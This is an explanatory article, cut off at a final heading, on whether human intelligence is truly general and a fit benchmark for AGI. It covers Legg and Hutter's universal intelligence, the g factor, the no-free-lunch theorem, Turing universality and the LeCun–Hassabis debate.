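# Human general intelligence as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence

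## What general intelligence means when people are the example

General intelligence is the ability to learn and act well in many different domains, including ones the learner has no built-in preparation for. It comes in degrees, and people are the usual example of it. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, largely by instinct. People have no instinct for either, but they can learn to build both, as well as to drive, prove theorems and fly to the Moon. Chimpanzees, close relatives of humans with brains about a third the size, do none of this. Researchers disagree about what in human minds accounts for the difference.

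Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence, and most definitions of it refer to people in some way. This raises three questions. Are people a reasonable reference point for generality? How do they manage evolutionarily novel tasks, meaning tasks that did not occur in the environments where their ancestors evolved? And does the human brain, a physical object that already manages such tasks, show that a general machine is possible?

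Some of the disagreement over these questions is about words. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Whether or not LeCun confused them, the two ideas are different, and writers often conflate them with human-level performance and the g factor.

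### Breadth, level and the universal ideal

Universal intelligence is good performance across all computable environments. An environment is computable if a Turing machine could generate its behaviour. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, by following a finite table of rules. Given enough time, Turing machines can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Brains and real computers have limited time and memory, so at best they approximate this model.

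In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned the ideal into a formula that adds up an agent's expected success in every such environment, giving simpler environments more weight. No finite system, including a person, does well in all of them, but a system can fall short of the ideal and still be very general. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the If Anyone Builds It online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, points out that a peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale descends miles below the surface, but people have flown faster and gone deeper in machines they designed. The page also concedes that people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of a game. It advises judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it already knows.

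Human-level AI is a machine that performs about as well as people do. The term describes how well a system performs, whereas generality is the range of things it can do, and a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess above the human level and did nothing else. Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. They compare Deep Blue with a very simple learning program, which keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has earned the most reward. This program would be hopeless at chess, but it would still rank above Deep Blue in universal intelligence because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere.

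Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, tried to measure capability and generality separately. They plot an agent's success rate against problem difficulty. Capability is the area under that curve, and generality depends on how abruptly the curve falls. An agent that solves every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it has maximum generality, however low the cut-off.

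Their worked example shows why this differs from counting tasks. Two agents attempt 24 items spread over six tasks, and each gets 62.5 per cent right on average. Agent A scores something on every task, while agent B fails two tasks completely, so counting tasks makes A look more general. Sorting the items by difficulty shows that B is more general, because it is reliable on the easy items and drops off sharply on the harder ones. Its failures come from a lack of capability. A is patchy at every level of difficulty and gets every item of one kind wrong.

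The method depends heavily on a sensible measure of difficulty, which is easier to find for puzzles than for everyday tasks. Still, capability and generality do vary separately in real data. On 25 letter-series problems, one person was more general but less capable than the program that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used for comparison. On a different benchmark, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. Both tests cover a narrow range of tasks, so they can't show whether people or programs are more general across everything worth doing.

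AI researchers have mostly graded breadth more roughly, using people as the standard. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, Morris and colleagues separated the depth of a system's performance from its breadth in 2023 but allowed only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that generality is a matter of degree and proposed five levels. A system at the top of their scale can perform the entire suite of human cognitive tasks, so the human range marks the end of the scale even though its designers kept breadth separate from level of performance.

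### The g factor

Psychologists used the phrase "general intelligence" long before AI researchers did, but they meant something different by it. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, including subjects with little obvious in common. He found a correlation of 0.83 between classics and French, and 0.51 between mathematics and music. He proposed that a common factor, g, explained these correlations.

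To extract such a factor, psychologists commonly give a battery of tests to many people, calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, and find the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. This combination, called the first principal component, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human samples, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, which is this statistical regularity, from psychological g, a supposed single mental capacity that produces it. The regularity is among the best-replicated findings in psychology, but the existence of the capacity is disputed. Godfrey Thomson argued as early as 1916 that scores would correlate in much the same way if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small, separate processes.

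Even if psychological g exists, knowing about it wouldn't settle the question about bees and beavers, because g summarises differences between people. An ability that all people share equally contributes nothing to it. Suppose that human brains contain a mechanism that lets people learn to drive, and that chimpanzees lack it. If the mechanism worked equally well in everyone, no battery of tests given only to people could detect it. A population of identical people would have no g factor, but all of them could still learn to drive.

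Studies of animals support the same conclusion. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists humans, other primates, mice, dogs and some birds among the species in which researchers have reported a g factor, and warns that the mechanisms behind it may differ between species. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), reviewing earlier work in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, note that the factor accounts for 38 to 43 per cent of the variation in mice's performance on five learning tasks, close to the human figure. In their own experiment, they tested 22 pigeons on associative learning, memory, flexibility and reaction time. A g-like factor appeared only when they left out the reaction-time task, so the evidence for pigeons is weak. The evidence for mice is stronger, but mice still have nothing like the breadth of human abilities.

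Krakauer analysed language models by treating published benchmarks as the tests and the models as the people taking them. For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the first component accounts for 90 per cent of the variance (4.50 out of a possible 5, since each standardised test contributes 1). If the size of g measured generality, these models would be more general than people. The likelier explanation is that early models do badly on everything and later ones do well on everything, and they all learn from overlapping text, so their scores rise together. On a battery of four benchmarks, the share falls from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards, though the latter figure rests on four models and Krakauer calls his results provisional.

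IQ has the same limitation, since an IQ score ranks a person relative to a larger group and does not measure how much that person can learn.

### Many tasks, and several at once

A person who can cook, play the cello and fill in a tax return has breadth, the ability of one mind to do many different tasks. Doing two or more tasks at the same moment is concurrent multitasking. In everyday speech, "multitasking" can mean either. Claims about general intelligence are about breadth, so people's poor performance when two demanding tasks compete for their attention does not by itself count against their generality. Similarly, running a thousand copies of one program side by side does not make a computer general.

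Breadth can mean what a system can do today or what it could learn to do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI partly by whether the system can learn tasks or can do them out of the box. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difficulty by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns fast but can do very little. People look far more general when judged by what they could learn, since nobody is born able to drive and most adults cannot fly a plane, though many could learn.

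The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book points out that the algorithms behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, could also master chess and Atari games, and so were more general than Deep Blue. That is true of the learning method, but DeepMind trained separate networks for the different games. A person who takes up chess can keep playing Go with the same brain.

### New means and new ends

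Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits spread because their carriers leave more surviving offspring. It can produce traits that repeatedly helped ancestors survive and reproduce, such as a bee's building routine, a taste for sugar, and mechanisms for learning. It cannot produce innate knowledge of rockets or skyscrapers, because no ancestor encountered them, but a learning mechanism favoured for other reasons may also work on them.

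People can use those mechanisms to pursue old ends by new means, or to pursue new ends. Driving to the supermarket is a new means to an old end, since hunger is far older than cars. Standing on the Moon seems to be a new end. But whether an end counts as new depends on how it is described. Legg and Hutter observe that an animal in a laboratory has a fixed goal in the narrow sense (more treats) and a flexible one in the broad sense (whatever trick or puzzle the experimenter chooses to reward). By the same reasoning, a sceptic could describe the Moon landing as an elaborate way of pursuing status, which is an old end.

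Formal definitions of intelligence tend to cover only the means of reaching goals, not the adoption of new ones. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the reward signal comes from the environment, and the agent must learn how to get more of it. An agent could score very highly without ever adopting a goal of its own. Learning to drive is therefore direct evidence of general intelligence in roughly their sense. Wanting to go to the Moon is evidence about human motivation, and it bears on generality only if a general mind must also be able to acquire new goals.

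### One person or all of humanity

LeCun's favourite evidence that human intelligence isn't general is chess, which he says people play terribly because they lack the memory to search through the possible moves. Hassabis answered that it is remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Both remarks can be true, because LeCun was talking about one player at a board and Hassabis about what a great many people have produced over centuries.

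Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the ambiguity of "human generality". Sometimes it means the range of abilities of an average educated person, who can plan, move about, reason abstractly and recognise objects. At other times it means that human intelligence as a whole can specialise in anything, such as medicine, plumbing or advanced mathematics, even though no individual masters all of these. They reject both as grounds for calling people general, but the distinction holds whether or not they are right.

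Definitions of AGI need to specify whether they mean the abilities of one person or of humanity, and many don't. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no well-defined comparator, because there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities into a total, and no fixed budget of time and resources. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) does name a comparator, a well-educated adult, and tests for ten broad areas of cognition drawn from research on human abilities. This is a much lower bar than the abilities of humanity. A machine could meet it and still be unable to get to the Moon, just as a well-educated adult working alone would be.

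The examples people usually offer as proof of human generality differ a good deal in how many people can do them and how much training and help they require. Most adults can learn to drive within months. Few ever do original mathematics, and those few need years of training. Everyone who has flown to the Moon has relied on the labour of thousands of others and on cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that generations build up beyond what one person could invent.

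## The view that people are general learners

People are better than chimpanzees at metalwork, algebra, sailing and thousands of other things. Researchers who regard people as general learners think a single general ability to learn explains most of this advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended the view for years, and Demis Hassabis argued for a version of it in his exchange with Yann LeCun.

The argument starts from the number of human skills and how recent most of them are. Human ancestors did not practise programming or chemical engineering, so natural selection cannot have made these skills instincts. People might still have gained a separate advantage over other primates in each skill, but thousands of such advantages would be a remarkable coincidence. It is more likely that the skills draw on some of the same abilities, and that people have more of these than chimpanzees do.

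This conclusion doesn't require the brain to have a single module for general intelligence. The shared abilities might come from new mental processes, improvements to old ones, a bigger brain or some mixture of these, and nobody knows how many shared abilities there are. Even someone who thinks language alone explains the human advantage could accept the argument, because language would then be what the skills share. It is harder to determine how much different tasks have in common and how far the shared abilities extend beyond the tasks people already do.

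### What different tasks have in common

Captaining a ship and working as a smith look like very different jobs, and knowing about ships is little help in metalwork, but both involve breaking a long job into familiar chunks, putting them in order, and correcting one's movements while making them. A change to the brain that improved movement control would therefore produce both better sailors and better smiths, and probably better spear fighters too. An ancient Greek who knew nothing about the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, would have had little reason to group these jobs together. The full explanation must be far more complicated, since building a ship, for example, also requires someone to stay motivated through months of work.

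The more two tasks have in common, the less someone who has learned one has to learn to do the other. Someone who can drive a red car needs no extra lessons to drive a blue one, because the two tasks pose the same problems. At the other extreme, a program can play perfect noughts and crosses and be useless for everything else. Most serious disagreements are about pairs of tasks in between, such as engineering and understanding other people. Someone who thinks these two share a lot will expect a machine that is good at one to learn the other quickly.

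Defenders of the view suspect that people underestimate what tasks have in common, because they can see how a ship differs from a forge but cannot see the mental processes behind using them. They also argue that brain research has already revealed processes that serve many tasks and will probably reveal more, so we should believe now that tasks have more in common than we can yet identify.

Some results in AI research have counted against this view. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, notes that programs had mastered chess, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and driven cars without general intelligence. People who had expected those tasks to require it learned that the tasks had less in common with the rest of human thought than they had seemed to. The post predates large language models, which use one network for many kinds of task, so the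 evidence now looks more mixed.

The same post questions whether general intelligence is a good way to get things done. It imagines minds with three abilities (social, spatial and scientific) and defines a mind's power as the product of its scores in them. A mind with scores of 10, 10 and 10 has a power of 1,000, whereas one with 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. If the two were equally hard to build, the specialist would be the better choice, even though multiplying the scores favours balance. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that a specialist could be more powerful. In the discussion below the post, a commenter replied that people learned to specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, before evolution produced any creature with a mind specialised for them.

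### Memorised routes and maps

To illustrate what might make some learning more general, If Anyone Builds It describes two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice separately memorises the turns from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth memorises a map of the town. Alice may well be faster on the routes she has learned, but she struggles whenever she has to go somewhere new. Beth can work out a route to anywhere in town, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps even use what she knows to design the streets of another town.

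Beth's advantage grows quickly with the number of places. In a town with 20 places worth visiting, someone who wanted to travel between any two of them by Alice's method would have to memorise 190 routes, even if each one worked in both directions. Adding one more place would add 20 more routes, while Beth would only have to add one point to her map.

A learner who understands several domains can also make plans that draw on all of them. AlphaGo could try to win only by choosing legal moves on the board. A desperate, unscrupulous human player could also phone the opponent's hotel room at three in the morning. To think of this, the player has to know that phones wake people up, that tired people play badly, and that the opponent chooses the other side's moves. None of this knowledge is about Go, and the player can combine it without having been taught to.

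The story of Alice and Beth describes a difference between learners but doesn't explain how a brain comes to learn as Beth does. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there is no mature formal theory of generality, and that they can't turn "a wider range of environments" into a precise measure. Their evidence that people are more general learners than mice is simply what each species manages to learn.

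### Limits that the view accepts

Defenders of this view accept that people cannot learn everything and that they learn some things better than others. Almost every child learns to walk, because evolution prepared people for it, while many adults never learn calculus, which is much simpler by any objective measure.

Some problems are beyond every possible mind. A secure hash function turns a piece of text into a string of characters by a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose that someone picks a long random text, computes its hash and writes a tiny program that only prints the original text. This program would beat any person, and any machine that could fit in the universe, at finding the text behind that hash, unless they found a way to look inside the program. So no mind is better than every other at everything, but this does not mean that there is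 nothing special about how much more people can learn than chimpanzees.

The view also allows for machines that are general but weaker than people. Human brains evolved from those of earlier primates, so people have specialized abilities for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other, as well as whatever makes them general. A machine with the general abilities but not these specialized ones might do worse than a person at most things and still be able to learn far more than a chimpanzee can. A machine could also be more general than people. If it could rewrite its own code, it might give itself a faculty designed for programming, whereas human programmers rely on brains that evolved for other purposes.

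### Why generality is possible in an orderly world

A mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem seems to threaten the whole idea. Averaged over all possible problems, no problem-solving method does better than chance. François Chollet, an AI researcher, took this to show that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), using rules for predicting a coin. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded.)

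Suppose that a coin comes up heads 73 per cent of the time. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal for this coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the first flip. After 73 heads in 100 flips, it gives 74/102, or about 0.73, which matches the fixed rule that was right from the start. With a different coin that gave 7 heads in 100 flips, Laplace's rule would give 8/102, or about 0.08, while the fixed rule would still give 0.73, so Laplace's rule is the more general of the two.

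People are more general still. If the coin repeats heads, tails, tails over and over, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of about 1/3 for heads. A person spots the cycle and soon predicts every flip with near certainty. Yudkowsky ranks only an ideal method, Solomonoff induction, above people. It considers every sequence a program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. With enough data it would find any pattern that has a short description, but no real computer can run it.

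None of these methods would work if every sequence of flips were equally likely, because even a thousand heads in a row would not help predict the next flip. The no-free-lunch theorem gives worlds like that the same weight as orderly ones, but we live in an orderly one, where the past usually helps predict the future. Yudkowsky points out that this is still true on the Moon, which is partly why people can function there.

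This is a good answer to the claim that the theorem rules out general intelligence, but it doesn't show how close people come to the ideal. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues that they are far from it, because they would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a complicated Turing machine chosen at random. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do this. If so, we can't use the test to judge whether people are more or less general than any other finite mind.

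Chollet also argued that a human brain would struggle to control an octopus's body because the brain has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head. Yudkowsky accepts that the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, may be specialised in this way. But he expects that people sitting at a console could learn to operate an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to drive cars and fly planes with simple controls. In his view, a general learner can have quite specialised parts if the whole brain can work around their limits.

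### Hassabis on chess and the 747

Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he answered LeCun in December 2025. He stepped down in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, and is now the company's chair. He also helps to direct the new DeepMind Institute, which defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

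Hassabis's evidence for human generality is that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, have invented things as different from those activities as chess and the 747. He grants that even Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian chess champion, may not play optimally, because his memory and his time to choose a move are limited. But Hassabis is impressed that a brain that evolved for foraging can play anywhere near that well.

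In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis gave an example that is easier to assess than the 747 because it involves one brain rather than many. He was a student when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and he found Kasparov's brain more impressive than the machine because it could compete with Deep Blue and also speak five languages, engage in politics and drive a car.

Inventing chess is better evidence of generality than playing it. Hassabis remarked in the same conversation that people design games to be challenging or fun for other people. Games that nobody could learn would never have caught on, so it isn't surprising that people can play the ones that survive.

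### Are brains general because they are Turing machines?

Hassabis also made a more theoretical argument. He wrote that the architecture of a general system is, in principle, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", as The Decoder reported, and that human brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. (Foundation models are large networks that developers train on broad data and then use for many purposes.)

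A system is Turing-universal if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. People come close to this standard, because anyone who can follow simple instructions could work through any computer program by hand, given enough paper and patience.

But some extremely simple systems are also universal. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton made up of a row of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1 and all update at the same time. A cell containing 0 copies the cell to its right. A cell containing 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours contain 1, and otherwise stays 1. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting pattern. Yet nobody would call it intelligent. It can do something useful only if someone works out the right program and encodes it in the starting pattern.

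Ordinary computers show the same thing. The IBM computer behind Deep Blue could have run many kinds of programs, but it ran a chess program. If universality were enough for general intelligence, Deep Blue would have had it. Something other than universality must therefore make Kasparov more general than the machine that beat him at chess.

Hassabis could reasonably reply that he was describing an architecture that learns. Rule 110 carries out whatever program is in its starting pattern, whereas a learner has to work out what to do from experience. Learning is much closer to what people mean by general intelligence. But a system can be universal without being able to learn, so the fact that brains are approximate Turing machines doesn't show that they can learn everything computable.

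No computer program can learn to predict every computable pattern. For any program that learns to predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, someone could write a second program that runs a copy of the learner, checks its prediction and outputs the opposite digit. The resulting sequence is computable, but the learner gets every digit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. If a brain is equivalent to a Turing machine, it will also fail on some computable sequence, so people cannot literally learn everything computable. Hassabis's view is more plausible if he means that people can learn a very wide range of the patterns that the world actually contains. That would also fit his concession that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns.

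The phrase "given enough time" is also a problem, because with enough time even a crude program could learn a great deal by testing every possible program, shortest first, until it found one that fitted the data. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, the length of about a dozen typed characters, and a computer that tested a trillion of them every second would need about 40 billion years to test them all. People learn to drive in months, and much of what makes them impressive is their skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill they gain from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. An argument that allows unlimited time leaves this efficiency out.

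The comparison with Turing machines is more useful for arguing that computers could match brains. If brains do nothing that a Turing machine cannot do, a computer could in principle do whatever they do, however general or specialised they are. Hassabis is working on that assumption. In Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, a transcript of his appearance on DeepMind's podcast, he says that nobody has yet found anything in the universe that is non-computable. He accepts that if the physicist Roger Penrose is right that the brain relies on quantum effects, classical computers would never have whatever those effects provide.

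## The view that people are specialists

In February 2026 Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues argued that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. They doubt that brains are Turing-universal, but LeCun doesn't think it matters much whether the brain is an approximate Turing machine. Either way, they argue, a real person has limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, natural selection made people very good at learning what mattered for survival, and people think their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

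Much of this is compatible with the view that people are general learners. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people have an incredible ability to adapt, but they object to calling the range of that ability general. Whether it counts as general depends largely on what we compare it with.

### Is it circular to call people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues accuse their opponents of defining generality in human terms and then using people as the model of it. People will do well on a list of important abilities based on what people do, such as planning, abstract reasoning and fine movement, but they would do badly on a list based on what bats do, such as finding insects by echolocation. Intelligence tests have the same bias, so they cannot reveal an ability that everybody lacks. François Chollet, in a passage that Yampolskiy (2021) quotes in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*,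 notes that the tests include only tasks that people can do, because any others would be pointless.

This is a fair criticism of definitions that equate generality with the human range. It doesn't work against a definition based on learning in many domains without built-in preparation, because that definition doesn't mention people. We can apply that definition to bats, which never learn to build dams, and to people, who have learned to build both dams and sonar. Someone still has to choose the domains, and nobody has a list free of human interests. But chimpanzees would outscore people only if the list gave heavy weight to things like climbing, so bias in the list probably doesn't explain why people look more general.

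### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. Programs play far better than he does, and they are not especially hard to write. LeCun attributes people's weaker play to slow search as well as limited memory. In a talk in India in February 2026, he said that people are also terrible at route planning and equation solving, which computers do well, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

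Whether someone is good at chess depends on the comparison. Perfect play would be a less human-centred standard, and it must exist because chess has a finite number of positions. But nobody knows what perfect play is, so we can't say how far short of it Carlsen or the chess programs fall.

The comparison also depends on whether we count the work that goes into each move. People play chess badly compared with computers, but extremely well given how few positions they examine. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, while a person can consider only a handful. Garry Kasparov still beat an earlier version of it in a 1996 match, so he must have been far better at choosing which positions to consider.

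People are worse than programs at chess, but that is a difference in skill. It would count against people's breadth if they couldn't learn the game at all. They can learn it, which is why Hassabis can treat chess as evidence of generality.

### Moravec's paradox

Computers mastered chess and calculus long before robots could walk reliably, although most people find walking much easier. Tasks that people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa, a pattern called Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The usual explanation is that evolution had a very long time to improve movement and perception, which animals need to survive, so people walk without noticing how much computation it takes.

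In 1998 Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another fifty years. LeCun thinks computers have not yet mastered some of these abilities, and has said that no robot can yet do what a cat can do.

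The paradox is good evidence that the effort a task takes is a poor guide to its complexity. It also weakens the idea that a mind able to do the most intellectual tasks could do everything else. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence for similar reasons. They use the phrase "strange intelligence" in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) for a machine that is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others.

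Goldfeder and colleagues go further and treat the paradox as a clear illustration that human generality is an illusion. That doesn't follow. Defenders of general intelligence already accept that evolution prepared people better for walking than for calculus. They are more interested in skills such as proving theorems, which people learned even though no ancestor survived by doing so. The paradox shows that people have specialised abilities, but they could also have a general ability to learn.

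### Tasks that no person could learn

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made a different case for the same conclusion in 2021. He imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people can't do these things either, so the machine does perform at a human level. Human-level AI and AGI are therefore different goals, though many writers use the terms interchangeably.

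Yampolskiy calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. By this definition, people are not general if a program can learn even one thing that they can't, and he offers several examples. Programs can estimate what someone's face looks like from a recording of their voice, recover passwords from the sound of typing, and predict from a photograph of the back of the eye whether a person smokes. He thinks no person could learn to do any of this without a computer.

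It is hard to prove that nobody could learn a task. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast people can take in the necessary information and checking whether 120 years would be enough. Someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping, for example, would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words. But this would show only that people can't learn the task the way a computer does, since they might be able to learn it from far fewer examples.

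Chollet describes a pair of puzzles that give better evidence that people are specialists. People are fairly good at finding a short route through all the dots on a page. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining dot. The dots and the rules are almost the same in both puzzles, so whatever makes people good at finding short routes must be quite specific.

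LeCun has suggested a more drastic test, in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that permanently shuffles its fibres. All the information would still reach the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene would arrive far apart. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, so LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people. Nobody has tried this, but he is probably right. If so, the visual cortex relies on a built-in assumption about the world. That wouldn't show that the whole person is a specialist, because an adult who understood the problem could build a second device to unshuffle the signals, just as Eliezer Yudkowsky expects people to steer an octopus-like robot from a console.

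Yampolskiy's definition also sets a standard that nothing can meet. For any program that learns to predict sequences, there is a computable sequence that it always gets wrong, and a second program could print that sequence. So no program can learn to do everything that other programs can do. Yampolskiy equates AGI with superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people, but on a strict reading of his definition even a superintelligence would not be general.

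### Counting what a brain could compute

LeCun has also tried to calculate how specialised people are. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, describes the optic nerve as a cable of a million fibres. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, so that the brain receives a million bits from one eye. A rule for recognising a face is then a Boolean function, which gives a yes or no answer for every possible pattern of bits.

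With 3 bits, for example, there are 2³ = 8 possible inputs, from 000 to 111. A function gives a yes or a no for each input, so there are 2⁸ = 256 different functions. If a device has 4 bits of storage that determine which function it computes, the storage has only 2⁴ = 16 possible settings. The device can therefore compute at most 16 of the 256 functions, however it is designed.

A million fibres have 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. For the brain, LeCun assumes 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and allows 32 bits to describe each one, for a total of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. The brain can therefore compute at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) of the functions. If learning works by changing synapses, this limit covers everything a person could ever learn to recognise. The exponent for the brain has 16 digits, while the exponent for all the functions has about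 301,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but by the same standard every physical device is a specialist. To be able to compute any function of its inputs, a device needs one bit of storage for every possible input. With only 300 fibres, that would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ bits, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A person, a chimpanzee and the largest data centre on Earth all fall far short. The count gives us no reason to think that people are more specialised than anything else, and it can't help explain why people, unlike chimpanzees, can learn algebra.

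Almost all of the missing functions are also useless. "Say yes if more than half of the fibres are on" has a short description, but there are too few short descriptions for most functions to have one. Fewer than one function in 500 has a description even 10 bits shorter than the full table of its answers. The rest are as patternless as a list of coin flips, so knowing some of the answers gives no clue to the others, and the only way to learn one is to memorise the whole table.

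It would be more informative to consider only the functions that have a pattern and count how many of them people can learn. Vision through a shuffled optic nerve is probably one that they can't learn well. Nobody knows how many others there are, which is the most serious form of LeCun's worry about blind spots. He compares them to heat, because we describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the motion of each molecule, which might have a structure that we aren't equipped to notice. But people eventually discovered molecules with the help of instruments and mathematics, so a blind spot in our senses need not be permanent.

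### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that the no-free-lunch theorem makes true generality impossible. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published a version for optimisation in 1997.

In the learning version, a learner sees the correct answers for some inputs and has to predict the others. Averaged over all possible functions, every learner does equally well on the inputs it hasn't seen. Suppose that a learner is trying to identify one of the 256 functions of 3 bits. It sees that the answer is yes for 011 and 101, and no for 000, 001, 010 and 100. Most people would guess that the rule is "yes if at least two digits are 1" and would answer yes for both 110 and 111. A perverse learner might answer no for both. Four functions fit what they have seen:

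| Correct answer for 110 | Correct answer for 111 | Score for guessing yes, yes | Score for guessing no, no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| No | No | 0 | 2 |

Both learners average one right answer out of two. The same is true for any other guess and any other set of examples.

The optimisation version is about searching for a good input rather than predicting answers. A search method tests one input at a time and can use the results to decide what to test next. Averaged over all functions, any two methods that never repeat a test do equally well. Suppose the goal is to find an input whose answer is yes. One method tests 000, 001 and 010 in order, while another chooses each input based on earlier results. Each succeeds within three tests on exactly 224 of the 256 functions, because only 32 functions have the answer no for all three inputs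 it tests.

Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing between them, but the theorem also covers the procedure for choosing, because that procedure is itself an algorithm.

The averages treat all functions as equally likely. If the simple rule in the example has a 70 per cent chance of being correct and the other three functions have 10 per cent each, guessing yes twice scores 1.6 on average and guessing no twice scores 0.4. The theorem is a problem for general intelligence only if the world is as likely to contain one pattern as another (or has some similar symmetry). Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that the world is much more orderly than that. Yampolskiy himself quotes work by Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick that suggests why. The laws of physics have a lot of symmetry, and objects mostly affect what is near them, so data from nature tend to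 follow simple rules that neural networks can learn with few parameters.

Chollet had accepted the point about likelihood by 2019, when he wrote that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks. He still thought human intelligence is not adapted to most conceivable tasks, and gave examples such as multiplying ten-digit numbers and handling four or more dimensions. Examples like these are better evidence of specialisation than the theorem is.

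Goldfeder and colleagues give a second argument, which they treat as a restatement of the theorem. A system with finite energy can use it on a few tasks or spread it over infinitely many, leaving almost none for each. They therefore expect a system that both predicts the shapes of proteins and folds laundry to do worse at each task than a specialist would. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as an example of what a narrow focus can achieve.

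This argument is strong only if every task needs its own share of the energy, and what a system learns for one task may also help with another. Someone who memorises a map of a town, for example, can use it for every journey there. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks have a common structure, but harms it when they compete for the same resources. So how much a system should specialise depends on the tasks. Even if the best system for protein folding is always a specialist, that doesn't show that a mind can't be good at many tasks.

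### Legg and Hutter's formula

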